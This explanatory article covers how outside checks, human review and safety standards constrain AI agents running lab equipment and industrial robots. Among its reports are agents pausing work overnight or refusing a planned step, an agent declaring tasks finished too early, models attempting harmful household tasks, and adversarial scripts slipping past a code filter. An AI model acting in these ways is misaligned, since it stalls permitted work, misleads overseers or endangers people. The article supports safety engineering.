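Each retry could have been a permitted command on a permitted device at a permitted speed. A laboratory could add a rule against retrying in a foaming well, but only after someone had recognised the problem. Tetsuwan's system handled bubbles better in one reported case. The system detected them in a tube with a camera and messaged staff to propose moving the tube to a centrifuge and spinning it gently.

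### Setting bounds or reviewing actions

Developers disagree about what people should still do once such software is in place. Some want people to set the goal and limits and then leave. Automata (2026), which makes laboratory automation software, has demonstrated this approach with a plate left in the wrong slot. Its software detects the error and calls Claude, which diagnoses the problem and recommends a fix. The software then assesses the fix and replans the run without any action by an operator.

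Other systems have a person review the plan before the machine carries it out. AutoLabs, a system from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses AI agents to turn a chemist's written request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and a person reviews the instructions before the robot runs them. The reviewer sees the whole procedure and may notice a wrong quantity that breaks no limit. But a review before the run cannot catch problems that appear during it, such as foam forming after an hour. Under Exin's similar rule, the researchers had to approve the injection plan before the needle moved.

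The number of actions an agent takes is an argument for relying only on bounds instead of having a person approve each action. While tuning its laser, QuEra's agent evaluated about 12,500 combinations of settings. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one (an illustrative figure), the approvals would take almost 35 hours, and few people would still be reading each request by the end. QuEra instead relied on the system to detect when a setting made the laser lose its frequency and to return to the previous setting.

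QuEra reports that, in the same pilot, its laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from spending effort on ideas that looked right but were wrong. According to noze, Claude also could not diagnose hardware faults. QuEra says that its staff reviewed every step, yet the agent worked through hundreds of cycles overnight with nobody there. Both statements can be true only if staff did much of the review after the agent had acted.

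Tests with simulated robots give a further reason not to rely on an agent's own judgement. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always acted safely in the written versions but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of everyday risk.

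Models can also carry out plainly dangerous requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that two leading models attempted requested tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, in 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll. Both sets of tests used household scenes or objects rather than laboratory instruments. The results support putting limits outside the agent, but do not show whether a person should also review its actions.

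Agents can be too cautious too. QuEra's agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions that it considered even slightly risky, and noze reports that some experiments sat paused all night as a result. The team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. Its preference makes sense if a mistake would cost much more than a night's work. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, *L* the loss it would cause and *W* the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when

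*p* × *c* × *L* > *W*

QuEra's agent controlled hardware worth roughly $700,000. Suppose that a bad action would destroy all of it and that a lost night costs $2,000 (both assumptions are invented). Waiting for a reviewer who catches every mistake is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 0.3%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the chance has to be above about 2%. The 13.6% figure is the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in the coding experiment. Poor review therefore weakens the case for waiting, even though the action is just as risky.

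Another weakness of the pauses was that the agent chose when to ask, and a different model might choose differently. At Exin, the researchers first used Claude Opus 5.5, which planned the experiment but refused to insert the needle, reportedly because an interruption partway through could endanger the mouse. They replaced it with Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed to do it. If they had relied on the first model's caution as their safeguard, changing models would have removed it, whereas a rule in the checking software would have stayed in place.

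Much of the disagreement depends on whether a mistake can be undone. QuEra's software could return to an earlier laser setting within moments, so asking a person about each of 12,500 trials would have added little, whereas an injection into a brain cannot be undone. None of these pilots compared the same agent with and without human approval, so the case for treating reversible and irreversible actions differently rests more on reasoning than on measurement. On that reasoning, agents can try reversible settings freely within enforced limits, while a person approves irreversible actions and reads a new script before it runs unattended. A laboratory could also have the agent list its doubtful steps before staff leave. Someone could then approve or forbid each one, and the agent could carry on overnight with the rest.

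## How software keeps a command within operating limits

An agent can safely work overnight only if something blocks commands that would break a limit. A command can be valid code and still be unsafe. For example, a pump can correctly carry out an error-free command to add all of a catalyst at once, causing the reaction to heat up faster than the reactor can cool it. Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026) call this gap between valid code and safe operation the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". Their paper, *Safe-SDL*, proposes a framework for self-driving laboratories, where AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out.

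### Why the check sits outside the planner

The need for an outside check depends partly on how well AI models recognise danger. Zhang and colleagues cite LabSafety Bench, which tests how well models identify laboratory hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions. They report that models often failed to identify hazards, but give no scores. Two newer benchmarks provide scores for more recent models.

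*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, March 2026) reports results for more than 30 models on 164 tasks, with pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 77.1%, compared with 92.0% for people. The gap was wider when models had to identify the hazards, explain the danger and plan a safe response in a more open format. On a score that averages these abilities, GPT-5.2 got 53.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 52.6% and people 87.3%. The lower scores are the better guide to how an agent would perform at work, because it would have no list of answers to choose from.

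*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models, some of them newer, on 756 questions. The models had to use photographs, instrument screens and charts from real experiments to work out what was happening or what to do next. Most of the questions test general laboratory judgement rather than safety. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 45.8%, and the lowest score was 28.8%. People found the questions hard too. On a subset of 100 questions, five participants at PhD level averaged 45.9%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7's 43.7%.

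The best models may soon judge many laboratory situations as well as trained chemists do, if they don't already. They would still need an outside check, because laboratories put interlocks even on machines that trained chemists use. A check that compares a number with a limit gives the same result every time, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. *Safe-SDL* has two such checks. A "safety kernel" between the planner and the equipment approves each step, and a second check close to the device can still refuse a command that the kernel wrongly approved.

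### Range checks and interlocks

The simplest check, used in Model Hardware Standard drivers, compares a requested setting with a fixed minimum and maximum. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines range checks with checks on the state of the laboratory. A scientist or AI agent lists an experiment's devices, settings and steps, without writing the code that controls each device. Before the run, software checks the settings and the order of the steps. During the run, it checks conditions that can change, such as whether a device is free. It accepts a command to heat to 80 °C only if the heater is available, 80 °C is within its safe range and its calibration is valid.

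An interlock can be part of the device or part of the software that controls it. Many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, whatever command a program sends. Some incubators only signal an alarm when conditions go out of range, and the program must determine whether to stop. Yang and colleagues note that manufacturers rarely document this difference. A programmer who assumes that every device has a built-in interlock may leave an incubator unprotected.

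Interlocks can also protect the next step in an experiment. A machine that heat-seals sample trays has a metal plate that stays hot after the machine finishes. A rule could stop a person or robot arm from reaching in until the plate cools below a set temperature.

Checking that a setting is within range does not guarantee that the machine will stay within that range. If a heated block has a limit of 80 °C, the check would approve a setting of 79 °C, but the block might reach 83 °C before its temperature settles. Preventing this requires software that monitors the actual temperature.

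### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex arrangement, a design from control engineering, pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The untrusted controller might be a program that an AI agent wrote to heat a sample quickly and evenly. The trusted controller might only turn off the heater and turn on a fan. A monitor reads the machine's state and switches to the trusted controller if the untrusted one brings the machine too close to a limit.

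The monitor has to switch early enough for the trusted controller to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a metal block has a limit of 80 °C and can warm by at most 3 °C a minute. After the power goes off, the block warms by up to another 4 °C because the heating element is still hot. If the monitor reads the temperature every 30 seconds, the block can also warm by 1.5 °C between readings. The highest reading at which the monitor can safely leave the untrusted controller in charge is therefore

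80 − 4 − 1.5 = 74.5 °C

The Simplex architecture lets a laboratory use a controller that nobody fully understands, because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller. But this works only if the trusted controller can always bring the machine to safety from the point where it takes over.

Switching can also be a crude response, since turning off the heater may ruin a sample when slightly less power would have kept the temperature within the limit. Engineers must also decide when the untrusted controller can take over again. If it does so as soon as the block cools to 74.5 °C, the two controllers may keep alternating. A lower threshold, such as 65 °C, would avoid this but interrupt the experiment for longer.

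### Altering a command as little as possible

A control barrier function lets software reduce a dangerous command instead of handing control to another program. It is a function, *h*, of the machine's current state. Its value is positive when the machine is within its limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a heater with a limit of 80 °C and a current temperature *T*, a natural choice is

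*h* = 80 − *T*

The software lets this margin shrink, but more slowly as the machine gets closer to the limit. A common version of the rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive number that engineers choose. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per minute. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so for the heater the rule becomes

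d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.1(80 − *T*)

In this illustrative example, the permitted rise at 70 °C is 0.1 × 10, or 1 °C a minute. If an agent requests 3 °C a minute at that temperature, the software reduces the request to 1 °C a minute. At 79 °C, it permits only 0.1 °C a minute. Below 50 °C, it leaves the request unchanged because the permitted rise is more than 3 °C a minute.

If the agent keeps asking for 3 °C a minute from 70 °C onwards, the block reaches about 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79.5 °C after 30. It keeps approaching 80 °C but never crosses it. Without the rule, it would reach 80 °C in 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

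The value of γ determines how early the software intervenes. With γ at 0.5, the software would leave the same request unchanged until the block reached 74 °C. The experiment would run faster, but the heater would have to slow down more sharply over the last 6 °C. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing γ to suit how the machine behaves and what its heaters, motors or pumps can do.

To turn a permitted temperature rise into a command, the software needs a model of the machine. *Safe-SDL* uses the general form

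d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *x* is the machine's state and *u* is the command. The term *f*(*x*) describes how the state would change without a command, and *g*(*x*) describes how strongly the command affects it. Suppose the block is at 70 °C and loses 2.5 °C a minute to the room. To warm the block by 3 °C a minute, the heating element must supply enough heat to warm it by 5.5 °C a minute if none were lost. The software reduces the command to 3.5 °C a minute, so the block warms by 1 °C a minute.

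A machine usually has several limits, such as a maximum temperature, a maximum pressure and a minimum distance between two robot arms. Each limit has its own barrier function. The software looks for the command *u* that satisfies all the limits while staying as close as possible to the agent's command *u*_AI. It does this by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖² subject to the rule for every barrier function. If the agent's command already satisfies all the limits, the software passes it on unchanged.

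A mathematical result shows that a machine that starts within its limits will stay within them if every command satisfies the rules. This requires that in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies the rules. A reaction that produces its own heat can break this condition. Suppose it adds 4 °C a minute and full cooling removes only 3. The temperature then rises by at least 1 °C a minute, which the rule just permits at 70 °C. At 75 °C the rule permits only 0.5 °C a minute, and no heater or cooler setting can achieve that. The block will pass 80 °C even though the software followed the rule for as long as it could.

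In such a case, 80 − *T* is not a valid control barrier function, because temperature alone does not determine whether the reaction is still controllable. A valid function would also have to include the amount of unreacted material. The laboratory could instead limit how much material it adds, or how fast, so that cooling can always keep up.

### Simulating and testing a step before it happens

A dangerous amount of catalyst has to be caught before the pump adds it. *Safe-SDL* does this by treating each physical step as a transaction, much as a bank's database treats a transfer between accounts. A step goes through the following stages:

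1. The planner creates a request that describes the intended change, and the software logs it.
2. The software reserves the equipment, so no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. It simulates the step in a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory that sensor data keep up to date.
4. It tests the simulated result against the operating limits.
5. It carries out the step and aborts if the readings differ too much from the prediction.
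6. It confirms that the result matches the request and releases the equipment.

The simulation has to cover the whole path from the current state to the requested one, because a reaction that should end at 60 °C may pass 100 °C on the way. The software also has to reserve the equipment before the simulation starts. Otherwise another program could warm the reactor in the meantime, and the test would apply to conditions that no longer existed.

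Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI planner that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the request. The planner then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes the test. The paper calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements from the run. Safe-SDL is a framework rather than a field trial. Its evidence is mainly other researchers' benchmark results and descriptions of existing systems, so it does not show how often its checks would prevent an accident.

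A laboratory cannot take the catalyst back out of the reaction the way a bank's database can cancel a transfer that fails halfway. Aborting at stage five may therefore do no more than prevent further harm.

Yang and colleagues point out that when a device does not reply in time, it may be unclear whether the command ran fully, partly or not at all. Repeating "set the heater to 72 °C" is harmless, but repeating "add 5 millilitres" could double the dose, so the software should first measure what is in the vessel.

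### Tests in working laboratories

Yang and colleagues tried Experiment-as-Code in an automated battery laboratory at the University of Michigan, where it measured how well lithium sulphate solutions conduct electricity at six concentrations. The system operated a pump, a valve and a measuring instrument in the right order, and the results agreed with earlier studies. The old control software always measured density and viscosity too, but the new system let the researchers skip those steps. Yang and colleagues say this saved time and materials but do not say how much. They report no test in which the system received an unsafe command, so the experiment does not show whether its safety checks work.

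Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested their checks much more extensively in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. They built the safety gate for trapped-ion experiments at Duke and the University of Maryland. In such experiments, electric fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum while lasers cool and control them. The AI agent's code sets the laser frequencies, voltages and pulses. The code can reach the equipment only through a filter, which must issue an authorisation token for each call, and a token for one script does not work for another.

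The filter first scans the script for forbidden operations, such as attempts to run other programs on the host computer. It then runs the script in a simulation on a separate computer to list every operation the equipment would perform, and compares each one with the limits the operator has set for that device. No language model takes part in the decision, so the agent cannot win approval with a persuasive explanation.

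A person still has to authorise actions that could cause irreversible damage and commands to instruments that the simulation doesn't cover. The agent can't operate the most hazardous equipment. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

At Duke, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked with live ions. It wrote a set of calibration experiments in five stages and needed an operator's advice at only one stage. It also reduced magnetic interference from the power supply, but only with repeated advice. The agent tended to keep refining an approach that had stopped working and to declare the task finished too early.

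The Maryland test was narrower because, according to the paper, it used the live control hardware without a signal from trapped ions. QLab's summary, however, describes the work at both sites as live trapped-ion experiments. The Maryland test shows that the filter works with a second laboratory's equipment, but not that the agent can calibrate that laboratory's experiment.

The researchers also tested the Maryland filter with scripts written to find its weaknesses. The 1,932 scripts in this test included 631 realistic calibration scripts, and the filter approved all of them. If these are typical of normal work, the filter probably rejects fewer than about 0.5% of legitimate scripts (at 95% confidence). It blocked every script whose intended commands would have taken a listed device beyond its limit.

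However, the filter approved some scripts that fell outside this guarantee. Some used equipment that the operator had set no limit for. Others disguised a forbidden operation or used device features that the simulation did not reproduce accurately. Wang and colleagues designed the filter to catch an agent's mistakes, not to stop a determined attacker. They plan to replace the list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones.

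The paper is inconsistent about devices that the operator has not listed. According to its description of the design, the filter blocks scripts that use them and refers the scripts to a person. But its summary of the attack results includes unlisted devices among the cases that pass the filter. A laboratory that adopts the publicly available software should test how it handles these devices before relying on it.

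The simulation also cannot predict what the experiment will measure. In the simulation, for example, the light detector always counts zero photons. If a script raises a voltage when the count exceeds 10, the simulation never reaches that command and so cannot check it. Simulating every possibility quickly becomes impractical because each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths through the script. Twenty such measurements can produce more than a million paths.

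The filter therefore rejects scripts in which it detects this dependence on measurements. The calibrations at Duke were unaffected because they fixed every operation before taking any measurement. An experiment that must respond to its own results within a fraction of a second would need a different method.

### What a proof of safety assumes

Engineers can prove some properties of enforcement software mathematically. Zhang and colleagues cite a robot system called Safe-ROS, whose developers specify requirements such as stopping within a certain time whenever an obstacle comes too close. A program then checks whether the control software meets each requirement for every possible sequence of inputs in a model of the system. Engineers usually verify only a small fraction of the code this way and rely on ordinary testing for much of the rest, including the software that reads the sensors. Even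 a correct proof depends on assumptions about the limits, the sensors, the machine and the timing.

The limits must be correct and current. In the trapped-ion system, several channels can feed light into one beam. If the operator limits each channel but not their combined power, the filter can approve a script that makes the beam too strong. The filter also stores approved scripts so that it need not simulate them again, and lowering a limit does not cancel those approvals. If an operator lowered the limit in the heater example from 80 °C to 70 °C, a stored script that heats the block to 75 °C could still run until the operator cancelled its approval.

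The sensors must also be accurate. If the heater's sensor reads 5 °C low, the software receives a reading of 80 °C when the true temperature is 85 °C. It also slows the heating too late. At a reading of 70 °C it permits a rise of 1 °C a minute, although at the true temperature of 75 °C it should permit only half that. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 °C, they can set the software's limit to 75 °C.

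A sensor can also work correctly and still fail to detect a problem. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated synthesis that produced an unwanted compound with the same mass as the intended one. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it could not distinguish the two compounds, and the system continued to the next steps with the wrong material. The remedy was to add an instrument that works on a different principle.

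The model must match the real machine. In the heater example, the model assumes that the block loses 2.5 °C a minute at 70 °C in a room at 20 °C. Suppose someone adds insulation and the true loss falls to 1.5 °C, with losses at other temperatures changing in proportion. The software would still add heat to make up for the larger loss in the model. If the agent kept asking for as much heat as possible, the block would pass 80 °C and eventually settle at 95 °C, even with a perfect sensor.

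Finally, the software has to act in time. The barrier rule assumes continuous correction, but software checks at intervals. A rise of 1 °C a minute is safe at 70 °C if the software checks again a minute later. If the software stalls for 15 minutes while the heater keeps warming the block at that rate, the block reaches 85 °C. Other processes allow far less time. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of electric current, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

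Engineers often add protection that does not depend on the control software, because any of these assumptions can fail. Zhang and colleagues give the example of relief valves and rupture disks on pressure vessels, which open under excess pressure even if the whole control system has failed. For the heater, a thermal fuse could cut the power at 85 °C. It would work despite a faulty sensor reading, a wrong model or a stalled program, as long as engineers had chosen the right fuse and put it where the block gets hottest.

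## Safety functions in factories and how reliable they must be

Factory robots usually have two controllers, much as in the Simplex arrangement. The robot controller moves the arm through its work, while a much simpler safety controller can only slow or stop the arm. Engineers rewrite the robot controller's programs whenever the product changes, and those programs may include camera software or take instructions from an AI model. If those programs also controlled when the arm stops for a person, engineers would have to retest the stop after every change.

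ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the safety functions that an industrial robot and its surroundings need. A second standard, ISO 13849, covers how reliable the controls that perform each function must be.

### From sensor to brake

A protective device, such as a laser scanner, triggers a protective stop automatically. For example, a scanner might monitor the floor in front of a robot. It sends two electrical signals to the safety controller while the area is clear and switches both off when a worker or anything else enters. Because the missing signal triggers the stop, a cut cable or a dead power supply also stops the robot.

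A typical safety controller processes the signals in two separate circuits and compares the results. If either signal disappears, the controller cuts power to the motors through two switches in series, so that either switch can cut it if the other sticks. Power holds the brakes open, and springs close them when it is cut. In many robots, the motors slow the arm just before they lose power, which reduces wear on the brakes.

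When the worker steps back, a restart interlock keeps the robot still until someone outside the cell has looked inside and pressed a reset button. The robot should not restart just because the zone is clear, since a second worker might be behind the arm, where the scanner's beam does not reach.

*Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a German guide to ISO 13849, treats the protective device and the safe controls as parts of one safety function. An excellent safety controller therefore cannot make up for a poor sensor. To use invented figures, if the scanner fails dangerously twice in ten million hours, the safety controller once, and the switches and brakes three times between them, the whole function fails dangerously six times in that period.

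### Forms of protection in ISO 10218

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, which the integrator builds. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* notes that Part 2 has grown to more than 250 pages.

The oldest form of protection is a fence with an interlocked door. The robot can run at full speed because nobody can reach it, but production stops whenever someone goes in.

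With a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area, for example to load a part. Its motors stay powered so that it can resume quickly once the person has left, but the safety controller cuts the power if the arm moves during the stop. ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, listed this as one of four ways for people and robots to work together. The new edition of ISO 10218 incorporates that specification, and IBF Solutions lists only the other three as types of collaboration. One of those three is hand guiding, in which a person leads the arm by hand.

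Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot keep moving while people are nearby, as long as they stay far enough away. Sensors track the distance, and the robot slows or stops as someone approaches. This works with ordinary industrial robots. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* cites prices for collaborative robots that are 50% to more than 100% higher than those for ordinary robots, so adding sensors to an ordinary robot may be the better purchase.

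Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but keeps the contact too weak to injure. The standard distinguishes a hand trapped against a table, which cannot move away, from an arm that the robot pushes aside. It limits both pressure and force. The pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and the force limits matter most for broad or padded surfaces.

Those limits can make a robot very slow. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured the force and pressure of a small collaborative arm that tightened screws on an engine block. To stay within the limits for a trapped body part, the arm could move at no more than 50 mm a second where it might hit a head, 100 where it might hit a hand or chest, and 200 where it might hit a thigh. The job took about 35 seconds when the arm always moved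 at the lowest speed, and about 27 seconds when a laser scanner let it speed up while the worker was at a distance. Many installations have good reason to combine force and pressure limits with distance sensing in this way.

### How far away a person must be

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that still lets the robot stop before it reaches an approaching person. ISO/TS 15066 calculates it by adding up how far the person and the robot can travel before the robot stops, plus allowances for what the sensors may miss. If both move at constant speed until the robot brakes, the formula becomes

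*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *A*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ is the robot's. The reaction time *t*ᵣ runs from when the person comes within range until the robot starts to brake. The robot then needs a time *t*ₛ to stop, and *d*ₛ is the distance it travels while braking. The allowances *A* cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

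In this example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed ISO/TS 15066 assumes when no sensor measures the person's speed and the person is more than half a metre away. The robot moves at 1.0 metre per second, needs 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.15 metres while braking. The allowances total 0.3 metres. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with one of 2 seconds, the time a remote AI model might need to examine the scene and return a decision.

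| Contribution to the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot stops | 0.64 m | 3.68 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 2.00 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 6.13 m |

With the slower reaction, the robot would have to stop whenever anyone came within about six metres, and in many workshops someone is that close for most of the day. A remote model can still choose which part the robot picks up next, but a fast system close to the robot has to trigger the stop.

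Slowing the robot also shortens the required distance. If the robot in the example moves at 0.25 metres per second and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds and the distance falls to about 0.61 metres. A robot that slows as a person approaches can therefore keep working with the person closer to it.

The allowances depend on the sensor. A light curtain needs a reach allowance because an arm could reach some way between the beams before the curtain detects it. The allowance in millimetres is 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the width of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. If *d* is 40 mm, the allowance is 208 mm.

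### Performance levels

A correctly calculated distance protects nobody if the scanner has failed. ISO 13849 grades each safety function by its performance level, from *a* (the least reliable) to *e* (the most). The grade depends largely on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when a person needed it. For example, a relay fails dangerously if its contacts weld shut, because it can no longer cut the robot's power. Sticking open is not a dangerous failure, since it only stops the robot unnecessarily.

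The 2023 edition changed the measure's name from "probability of dangerous failure per hour" to "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour" but kept the mathematics the same, according to a note from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. At level *d*, the average must be below one dangerous failure per million hours.

Designers first determine the reliability level a safety function needs, based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether a person could get out of the way. Then they calculate the level the design achieves. Better components raise it, as does a second channel that still works when the first fails. But if one of two relays welds shut, the fault may go unnoticed for years because the other still stops the robot, and if the second relay then fails, no protection remains. Automatic tests that find the first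 fault early therefore raise the calculated level. Designers must also guard against causes that disable both channels together, such as an overheated cabinet, and against software mistakes, which duplicate hardware does not remove.

ISO 10218 used to require level *d* and a particular two-channel structure for safety-related controls in general. The 2025 edition instead lists almost every safety function a robot installation could have and gives each a default level. Protective stops and reduced speed have level *d*, while the emergency stop button has level *c*, probably because people rely on the protective stop every time they approach, whereas the button is a backup that works only if somebody presses it. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are classed separately, usually with level *b*.

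A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment. This lets engineers spend money where the danger is greatest, but it also lets an integrator under pressure to cut costs argue for a lower level. The extra documentation guards against this only if someone competent reads it.

### From one cell to a fleet

A year has 8,760 hours. At exactly one dangerous failure per million hours, a single robot cell that runs all year has an average of 0.00876 failures a year, or one in about 114 years. A company with 1,000 such cells should expect

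1,000 × 8,760 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 8.8 failures a year

These failures can lead to injury only if someone enters the cell before the fault is found. The scanner may fail on a night when nobody enters, and an automatic test may find the fault before morning. Suppose that each failure stays hidden for one day, and that a person walks in front of the moving robot once every 100 days on average (both figures are invented). The 1,000 cells would then have about one unprotected entry every 11 years, and in some of those entries the person would get out of the way in time. If people entered ten times a day, someone would enter during almost every hidden failure.

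A worker beside one cell will probably never see a dangerous failure, but a manufacturer with 1,000 cells should plan to find and repair about nine a year. This calculation covers random failures, such as worn contacts. The average rate would not predict a software update that makes all 1,000 scanners miss dark clothing on the same day.

### A factory without staff

Some factories run for hours or days with nobody on the production floor. In a plant that machines metal parts overnight, robots might load the machines, vehicles carry the parts to storage, and software order new tools. People still come in to repair a gripper, clear a jam, remove metal shavings or teach a robot to handle a new part. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes how machines killed workers who had entered automated areas for similar reasons, to fetch parts in 1979, repair a robot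 in 1981 and clean up scrap in 1984.

In a plant that normally runs without staff, people depend on protective stops less often, but each visit is less routine. A technician may be alone, with no colleague nearby to press a stop button. Commands may also come from scheduling software or an engineer in another city, and neither can tell that someone is inside a machine. An open gate is therefore not enough protection during repair work, since somebody could close it and restart the robot.

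Technicians who work inside a machine usually protect themselves by lockout. The technician shuts the machine down, turns off its main power switch and locks the switch in that position with a personal padlock, so no remote command can restore the power. If four people work inside, each adds a lock and keeps the key, and the power cannot return until the last person has left and removed their lock. They then release any energy still stored in the machine, for example in compressed air or a raised arm, and try to start the machine to check that it stays off.

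Some jobs, such as teaching a robot a new path, must be done with the power on. For these, ISO 10218 limits the robot's speed to 250 mm a second. At that speed, the arm moves 25 mm during a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The technician may also hold an enabling switch, which triggers a protective stop when released.

Rare visits also make faults harder to find. Opening a gate tests its switch, so if people open the gate only twice a year, a failed switch can stay hidden for months unless someone tests it separately. According to Hauke and colleagues, ISO 13849 does not cover safety functions that people need no more than about once a year. A different standard, IEC 61508, rates those functions by the chance that they fail when needed.

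### Cameras that recognise people

A laser scanner reacts to a person and a forklift in the same way. Software trained on many images to recognise people could slow the robot only when a person is close, and let it move faster near a leg than near a head. Bricher and Müller tested four such methods on the screw-tightening task. The best cut the time from about 27 seconds with the scanner to about 23, a reduction of more than 15%.

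The cameras also reacted slowly. The longest measured delay between a person appearing and the robot reaching a safe speed was 305 milliseconds with the fastest method and 812 milliseconds with the slowest. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 metres in the shorter time and 1.30 metres in the longer. Errors in locating the person add to these distances, by up to about 0.15 metres with the most accurate method and 0.77 metres with the least accurate. Bricher and Müller measured the delays for only five minutes per method, so longer ones are possible. They tested one person doing one task, and describe the work as a feasibility study rather than a certified safety system.

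The bigger difficulty is establishing how often such software fails. Engineers can estimate how long a relay lasts from the record of many identical relays. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) adds a more precise way to turn such estimates into a failure rate for controls with one or two channels. Recognition software has no comparable record, because its errors depend on what the camera sees. One of Bricher and Müller's methods did not detect a person at all in certain poses. Someone who crouches in such a pose to pick up a screw remains undetected until they stand up. A second computer running the same software would probably make the same mistake, so duplication helps much less than it does with relays.

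To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a function fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure. One cell would take more than 340 years to collect them. A thousand cells could do it in about four months, but only hours with people nearby are informative, and a new version of the software may behave differently enough that the count has to start again.

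In Bricher and Müller's system, a separate computer recognises people and sends a permitted speed to a safety controller. The controller passes this speed to the robot reliably, but it cannot detect when the computer has missed someone. A laser scanner could cover that case by forcing a stop at close range, regardless of the camera software's output. The factory would keep a safety function with a known failure rate and use recognition only to let the robot move faster when people are farther away.

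Faster sensing on the robot itself may prove easier to certify. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its arm, which works without a fence at up to 10 metres per second, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features at level *d*. The company advertises "Physical AI" but says the arm's detection is based on measured distance. The certificate is therefore better evidence that fast distance sensors can be certified than that learned recognition of people can be. It also covers only the robot, so an integrator still has to assess each finished installation under ISO 10218-2.

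### Robots that need power to stay upright

Stopping a robot protects people only if the stopped robot is harmless. According to Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, separation monitoring is based on the assumption that a moving robot is hazardous and a stationary one is safe. This holds for an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance and may fall when its motors lose power.

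An emergency stop that simply cuts the power to a humanoid robot could drop it onto the person who pressed the button. These robots now weigh up to about 200 pounds (90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If the centre of mass of a 90 kg robot drops 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 800 joules, as much as a 10 kg toolbox dropped from roughly eight metres. A robot 1.8 metres tall could also land on someone 1.8 metres away, and adding that length to the separation distance in the earlier example would raise it from 1.19 to about 3 metres.

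The robot can instead stand still with its motors on, as in a monitored stop, or lower itself to the floor. Both require working motors, sensors and balancing software. The balancing software then becomes part of the safety function and needs evidence that it is reliable, which removes much of the separation between the two controllers. Lowering the robot also takes time. If it takes two seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 metres in that time.

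Manufacturers are trying several solutions. Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault such as a dead knee joint and, if it can't, collapses onto itself rather than toppling over. Dexmate puts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the weight low. Nvidia sells a safety system for humanoids that uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may continue. The company's robotics director argues that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must exchange information often. That may allow a gentler response than cutting the power, but each exchange is another way for an error in one to spread to the other.

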